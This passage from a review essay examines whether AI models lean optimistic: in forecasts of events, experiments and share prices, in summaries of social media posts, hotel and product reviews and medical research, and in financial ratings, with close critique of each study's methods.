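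The comparison also can't isolate preference training, because the trained models had also learned from demonstrations. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesise that Llama's training emphasised helpfulness while Qwen's gave more weight to truthfulness. Models in the same family share much of their training, so the nine Qwen and Llama pairs are better evidence about two companies' methods than about training in general.

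The useful comparison would be between base and trained models' separate estimates of success and failure. If training made models more optimistic, their estimates of success would rise and their estimates of failure would fall. Cho and Koshiyama have released all the responses, so anyone can make this comparison.

Other comparisons add little evidence about the cause. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, a 2024 study by Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions. It found that preference training made models less sensitive to wording that biases people, but more sensitive to changes that should make no difference. Only 176 of the questions tested acquiescence, according to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. The study supports the view that training changes how models respond to wording, but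 doesn't show that it makes them favourable. Marks and Vollberg's one base model rated gains more intensely than losses, which is still the more relevant clue that favourable judgment can exist before preference training.

### Forecasts checked against events

Unlike OptimismBench, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares models' probabilities with real events. It gave three models 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all with answers that became known between 2019 and 2025. The signed error on each question is the model's probability of "yes" minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. On average, Claude Sonnet's probabilities were 7.1 percentage points too high, GPT-4o's 11.8 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 14.0.

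These models overestimated how often events would happen, which isn't the same as optimism. Forecasting questions cover both welcome events, such as a treaty passing, and unwelcome ones, such as a war starting. An optimist would overestimate the chance of the treaty and underestimate the chance of war, while someone who expects too much change would overestimate both. To tell these biases apart, researchers would need to average the errors separately for welcome and unwelcome events, but Spiro sorted them by topic.

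Lack of skill could also produce these errors, as it does for the even-handed judge of conference papers. A model with little information that stays near 50% will overestimate on average when most of the events don't happen, and underestimate when most of them do. Spiro gave the models only a question and some background, and told them to reply with a number and no reasoning, so they may well have stayed too close to 50%. When they gave about 50%, the events usually happened less than half the time.

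The errors ranged from 7.4 points too high for geopolitics to 24.9 for technology. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters on Metaculus were also 25 points too high on technology, and across five topics the correlation between human and model errors was 0.87. Spiro infers that models inherited human biases from their training data. That would fit the idea that positivity in human writing contributes to the bias, but the evidence is weak. The human figure for technology comes from 16 questions, and because the humans and models forecast many of the same events, a run of failed technology projects would also make both look too optimistic.

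There are two other reasons to treat these results with caution. The models made their forecasts in 2025, after many of the events had happened, and Spiro flagged 27% of the questions because the models probably already knew the answers. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

Football matches offer a simpler test because neither side's win is the favourable result for a model with no preferred team. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four AI agents' forecasts for the tournament's 104 matches. All four were underconfident, since their top picks won more often than their stated probabilities implied. Favourites also did better than bookmakers' odds implied, so the agents might not look underconfident in another tournament. Still, the result is evidence against a general tendency for models to overstate the chance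 of whatever they predict.

### Experiments and scientific advances

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested forecasts by much newer models in October 2026. Six models read recent papers on language technology and proposed small follow-up experiments. For each experiment, the model set a threshold for the result and estimated the chance of passing it. Separate agents, run by two models, then attempted all 415 experiments, so a model's skill at running experiments had little effect on whether its own forecasts came true.

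GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 gave probabilities that were too high on average, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave ones that were too low. Similarly, the only two of the 16 models with a negative Skew in OptimismBench's main comparison were Claude models. This pattern could be read as a sign that Anthropic's training makes models cautious.

But the models were forecasting different experiments. Results passed the threshold in 20% to 38% of the experiments proposed by the four models that were too optimistic, and in 48% and 55% of those proposed by the two Claude models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set stricter tests, which required the edge of a confidence interval, not just the measured value, to pass the threshold. If all six models tended to give middling probabilities, those with hard tests would look optimistic and those with easy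 tests would look pessimistic. Similarly, graders who give most work about 60% of the marks look lenient when the work is weak and strict when it is strong.

The data could separate these explanations, because Kanke also had fresh copies of all six models forecast every proposal. If the Claude models gave lower probabilities than the others for the same experiments, that would suggest a real difference in outlook. The published comparison reports how accurate these forecasts were, but not whether they leaned high or low. In that comparison, the fresh copies were about as accurate as the agents that had designed the experiments.

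The errors can be much larger when a model predicts its own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved nine of them, or about 10%.

Forecasts of scientific progress seem to err toward pessimism. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built questions from 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. For advances published after their training data ended, all six models predicted dates that were too late on average, by 4.9 months for Llama 3.3 and 35.9 months for GPT-4o. Predictions from GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, were 9.5 months late on average.

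Part of this delay comes from the choice of events. Every advance in the test had happened by March 2026, and GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so a forecast made from that point could be at most a few months too early but years too late. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates a related effect in a simulation, where even a perfect forecaster's probabilities look too low if someone checks them before all the deadlines have passed. This happens because an event that occurs early can be counted right away, while one that never occurs can't be counted until its deadline. The size of GPT-4o's error is hard to explain this way, but smaller delays may not reflect pessimism.

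Wu and colleagues also asked models whether particular advances would happen by a given date. Some questions described a real finding, and others an altered version that had not occurred. The models were right between 45% and 53% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The models persistently favoured one answer, but which one differed between models. The altered findings often differed from the real ones only in scientific detail, so this test measures the ability to tell similar claims apart more than it measures optimism.

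*Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* which found that language models expressed more positive attitudes than people towards human-level AI. The study compared attitudes and had no outcome to check them against, so people could be too gloomy, models too hopeful, or both. A model could also be positive about a technology without predicting that it will arrive soon.

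### What matching professional forecasters implies

By 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus with ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, and the remaining difference could easily be chance. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another benchmark, though its human forecasts date from 2024 and the comparison relies on extrapolation.

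A forecaster with a large, constant tilt couldn't match professionals, but one with a small tilt could. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. It can be split into two parts:

Brier score = (average signed error)² + variance of the errors

In Spiro's study, GPT-4o had a Brier score of 0.183, compared with 0.084 for the human forecasters. GPT-4o's average error, or tilt, was 0.118, which adds its square, about 0.014, to the score. Removing the tilt would therefore have closed only about a seventh of the gap. A tilt of five percentage points adds just 0.0025. Most of the bots' progress since then must have come from smaller errors on individual questions, and a tilt of a few points could remain without showing up in the rankings.

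Some bots also have prompts that push against the tendency to predict that things will happen. In its standard prompt for yes-or-no questions, Metaculus tells its own bots to give the outcome if nothing changes, then describe one way the answer could be "no" and one way it could be "yes". It adds that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This may have helped on a question about whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. The professionals gave a 78% chance and the bots 20%, and Musk did not attend. Metaculus attributes the difference to the bots giving more weight to the status quo. One question isn't enough to tell whether the prompt overcorrects, and finding out what the models would predict without it would take more than accuracy scores.

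The results also apply only to the strongest systems. The bot that won the spring 2026 tournament gathered news from several services and combined the results of repeated runs. In the summer, the team of ten was chosen from 274 bots, and a team of all 274 finished 12.08 points behind the professionals. Asking a chatbot for a quick estimate, without news searches or a reminder about the status quo, is more like Spiro's experiment than like what the winning bots did.

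## Are AI summaries more favourable than their sources?

Researchers can compare a summary with its source straight away, without waiting for an event as they must with a forecast. They usually use sentiment software to score how positive the summary and the source are, then compare the scores.

A summary can become too favourable at two points. Suppose again that nine of twenty customers complain about a battery. A system that reads only the other eleven reviews misses the complaint because of what it selected. A system that reads all twenty and writes that "battery life may vary" softens the complaint by rewording it. If researchers know which items the system used, they can measure the two effects separately:

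total tilt = (selected items − all items) + (summary − selected items)

where each term is an average sentiment score.

### Social media posts

*Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) measured both effects on Weibo, a leading Chinese social network. In 2024 Weibo began adding AI summaries to some trending hashtags, each based on a small sample of the hashtag's posts. The study covers 2,421 hashtags with 644,485 posts, and the summaries drew on 22,172 posts, or about nine per hashtag. A sentiment model scored every text on a scale that usually runs from −2 to 2.

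| Text | Average sentiment | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 0.39 | |
| Posts selected for the summary | 0.45 | +0.06 |
| Summary | 1.04 | +0.59 |

Rewording therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the tilt. Liu and Zhang noticed that the system tended to select posts by influential users, such as verified institutions, which may explain the small effect of selection. They also point out that the Chinese government has long promoted "positive energy" online, so the results may not apply to other countries' platforms.

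Some of the rewording effect may arise because summaries exaggerate both praise and complaints. Suppose posts average +0.9 under seven hashtags and −0.8 under three, for an overall average of 0.39. A system that doubled every score would raise the average to 0.78, even though it treated praise and complaints alike. Weibo's summaries broadly followed the mood of the posts. Posts under hashtags with negative summaries were 1.12 points more negative than posts under hashtags without summaries, and positive summaries outnumbered negative ones by about 1,570 to 640. Analysing positive and negative hashtags separately would show how much of the positive shift comes from exaggeration and how much from favouring positive content.

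### Hotel reviews

*Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026), presented at a US Federal Trade Commission conference in March 2026, reports a similar result for hotels. It compares TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 hotels in 21 US cities with 96,630 customer reviews from the preceding year. Sentiment was scored from −1 to +1 with VADER, a program that looks up words in a list. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71.

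The average gap of 0.23 was 1.3 times the standard deviation of the gaps, an effect size of 1.30. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about nine in ten hotels had a summary more positive than their reviews. The gap was largest for hotels with few reviews and for those rated about 2.5 to 3 stars, where it reached 0.45. It shrank towards zero near five stars. The summaries therefore made good and bad hotels look more alike, which is the same fault as score compression in an AI judge.

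The design can't separate selection from rewording, and the scoring method may have created part of the gap. VADER adds up the values of a text's positive and negative words to get a total, S, and then computes

score = S / √(S² + 15)

so a text with many more positive than negative words scores close to 1, however many complaints it also contains. Suppose eight of a hotel's ten reviews score 0.95 and two score −0.25. Their average is 0.71. Now suppose a summary makes eight positive points worth +2 each and two negative points worth −2 each. Its total is 12, which gives a score of 0.95, although it contains praise and complaints in the same proportion as the reviews. If Quan and Shen scored whole texts this way, a fair summary could produce a gap as large as the one they found.

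The best hotels' scores also have little room for inflation because they cannot exceed 1, as is true of strong papers near the top of the scale in peer review. This limit may explain some of the difference in inflation between good and bad hotels.

David Holtz of Columbia Business School, who discussed the study at the conference, called the result striking but asked whether it would hold with other measures of sentiment. In *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, Holtz (2026) also objected that data from one website and one summarising system can't show that AI summaries favour positive language in general. Holtz, who disclosed part-time paid work for OpenAI, suggested testing other models and instructions. TripAdvisor's instructions to its system and any filtering of the output could matter as much as the model.

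Quan and Shen argue that AI summaries more favourable than the reviews they summarise may meet the FTC's definition of deception, which covers practices likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Their argument would be stronger if human readers, not just software, judged the summaries more favourable.

### Product reviews and news interviews

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California San Diego, tested models directly, without a platform's instructions or filters. It reports that summaries changed the sentiment of their source in 26.42% of cases, on average across six models and two kinds of text (Amazon reviews of electronics and interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN). Each summary covered a single review or interview, so the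 models could not choose which reviews to include.

The 26.42% figure includes changes in either direction. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and summary positive, neutral or negative, and any difference between the two labels counted as a change. The study's first version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), breaks down the changes for four of the models. The table shows the total for each direction as a percentage of all summaries.

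| Model | Reviews, more favourable | Reviews, less favourable | Interviews, more favourable | Interviews, less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9 | 8.1 | 14.2 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6 | 7.3 | 12.0 | 10.1 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 10.7 | 23.8 | 16.4 | 9.8 |

For product reviews, the shifts nearly cancelled out in three models, but Phi-3 Mini made reviews less favourable more than twice as often as more favourable. The most common change in every model was from positive to neutral. Interviews became slightly more favourable overall, mainly because negative ones turned neutral. In both kinds of text, more than half of the changes were towards neutral. The models therefore tended to make positive sources look worse and negative ones look better.

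Some of these changes may be labelling errors. Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's labels against the star ratings of 500 reviews, and 92% were correct. If it mislabelled 8% of sources and 8% of summaries independently, the two labels would differ in up to about 15% of pairs even if no summary changed anything. That is close to the total share of changes recorded for three of the four models on product reviews. The real share of errors is probably smaller, because a model that mislabels a review is likely to mislabel its summary in the same way.

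A summary can also reasonably get a different label from its source. One customer praised a tablet's apps and customisation but returned it because of its storage. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary mentioned the praise, the faults and the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but the summary arguably captured the customer's verdict. One of the paper's reviewers objected that people also choose what to emphasise when they summarise, and that the study had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues agreed that their study couldn't show whether models are worse than people.

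*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared AI-generated news summaries with human-written ones. It found that several of the more capable models framed events through emphasis and omission more often than the human summaries did. But it measured how often framing occurred, and framing can be positive or negative, so the result doesn't show whether the AI summaries were more favourable.

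The San Diego study found that about 10% of the summaries were noticeably closer in content to the first third of the source than to the middle third. Such a summary would be too favourable if the review opened with praise and left its complaints for later, and too harsh if the complaints came first. This could make summaries too favourable overall on a website where customers usually put the good points first.

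### Effects on readers' choices

In the most widely reported result from San Diego, people who read AI summaries of reviews said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the original reviews. The paper's abstract and UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, both describe the summary readers as 32% more likely to buy. The difference is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 62%.

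The researchers tested the 70 participants only on cases in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. Such cases made up only about 4% of product-review summaries in the breakdown for the four models. If each one raised willingness to buy by 32 points and all other summaries had no effect, the average increase across all summaries would be about 1.3 points. This estimate leaves out the summaries that made positive reviews neutral, which were more common and might reduce sales.

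The experiment shows that when a summary reverses a review's verdict, many readers follow the summary. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the product. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the reversal, because the experiment compared the summaries with full reviews and not with faithful summaries. A shorter text might make people more willing to buy even if its tone matches the original.

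A field experiment on a car-sales website in Asia comes closer to real shopping. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues randomly assigned 152,634 shoppers to see either no review summary or one of six versions. Three versions listed strengths and weaknesses, and three listed only strengths. Within each set, one version had no label, one credited a human editor and one credited AI. The researchers deliberately left out weaknesses, so the experiment tests the effect of one-sided summaries, not whether models tend to write them.

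| Label | Appointments, balanced summary | Appointments, strengths only | Purchases, balanced summary | Purchases, strengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51% | 2.70% | 70 | 85 |
| Human editor | 2.41% | 2.70% | 97 | 110 |
| AI | 2.97% | 2.47% | 38 | 87 |

The appointment figures are the share of cars viewed for which the shopper asked to talk to a dealer. Without a label, leaving out the weaknesses raised this share by a small but statistically significant amount. The increase in purchases could easily be due to chance. With prices averaging about $62,000, few people bought a car, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect on purchases.

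The AI label changed the pattern, with one-sided summaries leading to fewer appointments than balanced ones but more than twice as many purchases. Choi and colleagues suggest that people believe an AI summary reflects many reviews, so its list of weaknesses weighs heavily when they decide whether to buy. Holtz warns that comparing so many groups makes chance findings more likely, and that the apparent effect of the AI label may not generalise.

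On Weibo, Liu and Zhang looked for an effect on what people wrote afterwards. Because Weibo summarised only some hashtags, they could use a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups change over the same period:

effect = (after − before, with summaries) − (after − before, without summaries)

Suppose average sentiment rises from 0.80 to 0.90 under hashtags with positive summaries and from 0.40 to 0.45 under hashtags without summaries. The estimated effect is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. The subtraction removes the initial difference between the groups and any change in mood common to both. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the summaries. Liu and Zhang supported this assumption by showing that sentiment in the two groups had not diverged before the summaries appeared.

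The study compared posts up to the day a hashtag last appeared on Weibo's list of trending searches with posts from the next three days. The estimated effect was −0.041 points for positive summaries (margin of error about ±0.08) and 0.013 points for negative summaries (about ±0.12). Positive summaries are therefore unlikely to have caused an increase of more than about 0.04 points.

This is good evidence that offering the summaries had little effect on the mood of later posts, but weaker evidence about how the summaries affect people who read them. At the time, users had to scroll down to a folded summary and click to open it on a new page, so many of those who posted afterwards had probably never seen it. A summary at the top of a shop's review section, where Amazon puts its own, could have a larger effect.

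### Science and medicine

Summaries of research can mislead by dropping the limits on a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of three things:

- applied a result to a whole category of people or things instead of those studied
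- reported a result in the present tense, as in "the drug lowers blood pressure" instead of "lowered"
- recommended an action.

Generalised conclusions can be justified, so the test was whether the source contained them too. The odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves.

The comparison with people used 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised, while the models' odds of generalising were 4.85 times the experts'. Odds are not probabilities, so the abstract's phrase "nearly five times more likely" can overstate the difference. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that 68% of the models'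 summaries did, a little over twice as many. The comparison also left out Anthropic's Claude models, whose summaries of abstracts stayed closest to the originals.

The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. Twenty of the abstracts themselves contained one. The last column shows the results when the prompt told models not to introduce inaccuracies.

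| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Published trials often report treatments that worked, so overgeneralising their conclusions will usually make the treatments look better. One abstract reported that weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect their body mass index. Llama 3.3 wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in such patients. This leaves out the doses, the time limit and the negative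 finding.

But summaries can overgeneralise bad news too. In one of the study's examples, ChatGPT-4 turned the effect of disinformation on an experiment's participants into a general claim that it undermines people's belief in climate change. In another, Llama 3.3 summarised a trial in which patients had more blood clots on aspirin than on enoxaparin by stating that enoxaparin is more effective. ChatGPT-3.5 generalised a null result, writing that coffee "does not significantly increase" a type of irregular heartbeat. A summary can also be too favourable without generalising, for instance by calling a tiny improvement in 40 patients remarkable. The count of broad conclusions therefore measures how often summaries overgeneralise, and only some of those cases are positivity bias. To find out how many, researchers would need to count broad claims about benefits and harms separately.

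A summary that omits caveats can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true. *The Attention-Information Trade-Off* (Serra-Garcia, 2026) found this with human writers. Freelancers rewarded for attracting attention to scientific findings passed on less information but made no more factual errors. Most readers did not look for more information, and the attention-seeking versions left them knowing less and holding more biased beliefs. Checking AI summaries only for false statements would miss this problem.

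### What could explain the tilt

Lack of skill is a weaker explanation here than in peer review, because a reviewer has to find a paper's flaws, whereas a summariser is given the complaints or caveats in the source. A model might still misjudge which of them matter, but if that were the main cause, more capable models should lose fewer caveats. Most of the newer models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested instead drew broader conclusions than older ones from the same company. The larger gap for hotels with few reviews does suggest, as Quan and Shen argue, that a model falls back on a default when it has little information. As with the high scores in peer review, this does not explain why the default is favourable.

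Preference training is a plausible cause of the lost caution. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that human raters and reward models penalise hedged answers, and dropping hedges would broaden conclusions about harms as well as benefits. Peters and Chin-Yee offer a similar explanation but did not test it or compare any base models. The Claude models had also been through preference training, so any such effect must depend on how a company does that training.

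Whether a summary is more or less favourable in tone than its sources seems to depend on the task and its wording. The San Diego models made product reviews no more favourable overall and interviews only slightly more so, which doesn't fit well with a general bias towards good news. The large favourable gaps come from Weibo and TripAdvisor, where the system combines many people's opinions and follows instructions that outsiders can't see. Both companies also have reasons to prefer pleasant summaries. Wording affected science summaries too, where most models drew broader conclusions when told to avoid inaccuracies.

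The evidence for this account is still indirect, because the studies differ in their models, sources and measures of sentiment. In a better test, several current models would summarise the same sets of reviews, once with neutral instructions and once with a platform's own. People would summarise them too, and readers who didn't know who wrote each summary would judge how favourable it was. If the models' summaries were more favourable than the human ones only under the platform's instructions, the bias would come mainly from the product's design.

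## Is AI financial commentary too optimistic?

AI models predict rises in share prices more often than prices actually rise. There is much less evidence that their summaries of company reports are too favourable. Their buy and sell ratings mostly agree with those of human analysts, who hardly ever rate a company badly.

### Why finance is a hard test

Much of the text that models process about companies is already optimistic. Executives present their own results, and the analysts who rate shares may be overconfident or have business reasons to rate them favorably. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) collected 8,868 analysts' reports, of which 72% were bullish (expecting the share to do well) and only 26 reports were bearish. A faithful summary of a typical report will therefore be optimistic too.

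A summary can inherit a favourable tone from its source, add to it, or both:

total error = (source − facts) + (summary − source)

Suppose executives make ten points on an earnings call, where companies discuss their results with analysts. Eight are favourable, but in an impartial account only half would be. The table shows three possible five-point summaries of the call, with errors in percentage points.

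| Summary | Favourable points | Inherited error | Added error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 (80%) | +30 | 0 | +30 |
| B | 5 of 5 (100%) | +30 | +20 | +50 |
| C | 3 of 5 (60%) | +30 | −20 | +10 |

Summary A reports the call faithfully but misleads readers about the company. Summary C is the closest to the facts, even though it misrepresents the call. Comparing a summary with the transcript reveals only the errors that the summary introduced. Comparing it with the company's later results can also reveal errors carried over from the call, but those results depend partly on luck.

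A rising market can make an optimistic forecaster look skilful. *LLM-Enhanced Black-Litterman Portfolio Optimization* (2025) built portfolios from four models' forecasts. The portfolio based on Llama's forecasts, which the study describes as optimistic, grew by 67% a year. But the shares did well over that period, and holding equal amounts of each would have earned 36% a year.

Models may also reproduce outcomes from their training data instead of predicting them, as they probably did for some of the Metaculus questions. To prevent this, *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) gave models only past returns, with no company names. Testing models on events after their training data ends also avoids the problem, but it limits a study to a short and possibly unusual period.

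### Summaries of reports and earnings calls

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev's *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), an early study of tone, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to summarise a random fifth of companies' earnings calls and management discussions (the part of an official report in which executives explain the results) from 2009 to 2020. It measured tone by counting positive and negative words. Summaries of positive documents were more positive than the originals, and summaries of negative ones were more negative. The effect on average tone therefore depends on the mix of positive and negative documents.

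The summaries' stronger tone explained share-price movements around the publication date better than the originals' tone did, so it was not necessarily a mistake. The summaries' tone may have been more informative because they left out boilerplate and hedging. These results are provisional, since the paper's January 2024 version carries a notice that the researchers are re-evaluating their data, methods and conclusions.

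In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 300 management discussions and 297 earnings calls from large American companies in the S&P 100 in fiscal 2025. GPT-5.4-mini wrote summaries about 4% as long as the originals. Two other models then read either the summary or the full text and judged whether it supported a bearish, neutral or bullish view. Reading the summary instead of the full text changed the verdict for 31.5% of the management discussions and 24.9% of the calls. When the models reread the full text, their verdict changed for 7.0% of the discussions and 5.7% of the calls.

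The study compared four summarising models, and some tended to make the verdicts more bullish while others made them more bearish. It doesn't report an average shift across the models, so it doesn't show whether AI summaries are too favourable overall. The verdicts also came from AI judges, and human investors might have reacted differently.

Lost context caused some of the changes. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25% of the facts in the management discussions but 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers restored the missing context, the original verdict returned in 37% of the cases where it had changed, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of other facts. Losing context can exaggerate bad news as well as good, as it can in summaries of research.

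The two studies disagree about whether summaries help investors. Lee's team tested a commercial forecasting product and found that its forecasts were less useful when based on ordinary summaries than on the full documents. Judging from the reported percentages, the correlation between forecast and actual returns fell by about an eighth. How much the documents were shortened may explain the disagreement, since the summaries in *Bloated Disclosures* were 25–30% as long as their sources.

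### Buy and sell ratings

Hu and Zhao gave models the analysts' reports in three forms: with the analyst's rating in the first sentence, without that sentence, and with a false rating in its place. The models then gave their own ratings. The table shows how often these matched the analyst's rating or the false one.

| Model | Matched analyst, rating shown | Matched analyst, rating removed | Matched false rating |
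|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 87.4% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.9% | 89.5% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.6% | 79.5% | 35.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 97.6% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 78.8% | 60.4% |

GPT-5.1 disagreed with the analyst on only about one report in eight when it couldn't see the analyst's rating, so well over half of its own ratings must have been bullish. Much of that optimism probably comes from the analysts, because their arguments were still in the reports it read.

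The false ratings suggest that a stated opinion can also make models less favourable. Most of the original ratings were bullish, so most of the false ones were neutral or bearish, and models often adopted them. The models would have given some of these ratings anyway, since they sometimes disagreed with the analyst even when shown no rating.

Hu and Zhao also compared the ratings with returns over the next 60 trading days, adjusted for market movements. They counted the best 30% of these returns in each year as bullish, the worst 30% as bearish and the rest as neutral. By this standard, both analysts and GPT-5.1 were bullish far too often. But the 30% cutoff is a choice, and an analyst who recommends a share may not mean it will be in the top 30%.

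The analysts' ratings were right 33.1% of the time, and models that saw them did about as well. Assigning the same mix of ratings at random would also have been right about 33% of the time, and always answering "neutral" would have been right 40%. The analysts' ratings therefore gave almost no information about these returns, and models gained little by agreeing with them. Removing sentences with strongly opinionated words raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 33.9% to 35.9%, but a model could get the same increase just by answering "neutral" more often.

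Other studies show that models prefer some shares to others, which is different from being optimistic about shares in general. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave six models equally strong invented arguments for buying and selling each of 427 well-known American shares. Each model decided ten times per share, and the study scored its preference as

preference = |number of buys − number of sells| / 10

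Llama 4 Scout was the most one-sided, with average scores between 0.75 and 0.96 depending on the sector. GPT-4.1's averages ranged from 0.34 to 0.48. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest.

These scores measure how one-sided a model's decisions are, not its general optimism. The formula uses the absolute difference between buys and sells, so eight buys and two sells score 0.6, and so do two buys and eight sells. The scores show that most models made more one-sided decisions about large companies, which is not enough to support the study's conclusion that those models favour them.

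*Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was more likely to recommend buying shares in larger companies, and more likely to say it didn't know enough about smaller ones. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, found that seven models concentrated their recommendations on a few products, with Apple and Microsoft among the favourite shares. That study's prompts asked what to invest in, so the answers can't show whether the models would recommend too many shares if they could also reject them.

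### Price and return forecasts

Chen and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of signed error, though the model they tested, GPT-4o, is now old. They gave it up to ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed share and asked it to forecast the next month's return. Across 10,000 cases between 1926 and 2023, its forecasts averaged 2.2% and the actual returns averaged 1.15%, an error of about one percentage point a month. Compounded over a year, those are returns of about 30% and 15%. The forecasts were also well above the 1.4% average monthly return in the data the model was given.

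Part of the excess arose because the model rarely forecast a loss. Suppose two shares have returned an average of +3% and −1% a month, which is 1% across the pair. Forecasting zero instead of −1% for the second share raises that average to 1.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training data that expected returns should not be negative. That is a reasonable principle, but a forecaster who predicts higher returns for shares that did unusually badly should also predict lower returns for shares that did unusually well.

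Models also tend to forecast that recent trends will continue. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), each extra percentage point a share gained in the latest month raised a model's forecast for the next month by about 0.39 points. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude also gave the most weight to recent returns when forecasting the whole market. Such forecasts will be more optimistic after a rise than after a fall, so the period a study covers can affect its result.

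The best recent evidence comes from *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Models could look up the prices and news available on a given date between May 2025 and June 2026, then forecast a share's return over periods from one trading day to about six months. Shares rose in 51% of the 396 test cases, so a rising market did little to make optimistic forecasts look accurate.

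The table shows three leading models and a smaller open model before and after Guo's team trained it on actual stock returns. The last two columns follow from the others because the two kinds of error add up to the percentage of forecasts that got the direction wrong, and the difference between them equals the percentage of forecasts that predicted gains minus 51%. This assumes that models rarely forecast exactly no change.

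| Model | Predicted a gain | Correct direction | Predicted a gain, but share fell | Predicted a fall, but share rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 69% | 78.2% | About 20% | About 2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.2% | 79.4% | About 19% | About 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 70% | 81.6% | About 18% | About 0% |
| 30B model before training | 72% | 67.9% | About 27% | About 6% |
| 30B model after training | 54% | 78.3% | About 12% | About 9% |

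When the leading models got the direction of a share price wrong, they had nearly always predicted a rise. GPT-5.6 predicted gains for about 40% of the shares that fell, but falls for only about 4% of those that rose. Lack of skill alone doesn't explain this imbalance, because the trained model was right about as often as GPT-5.6 and its errors were much more balanced. Models may predict a rise by default when they find no clear evidence, much as AI reviewers seem to start from a high mark.

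The average forecast may have been only slightly too high, because the models also predicted moves that were too small, typically about 40% of the actual size. Suppose every share moves by 5% and 51% of them rise, for an average return of 0.1%. A model that predicts moves of 2%, with 69% of them upward, has an average forecast of about 0.8%. That is only 0.7 percentage points too high, even though the model greatly overestimates how many shares will rise.

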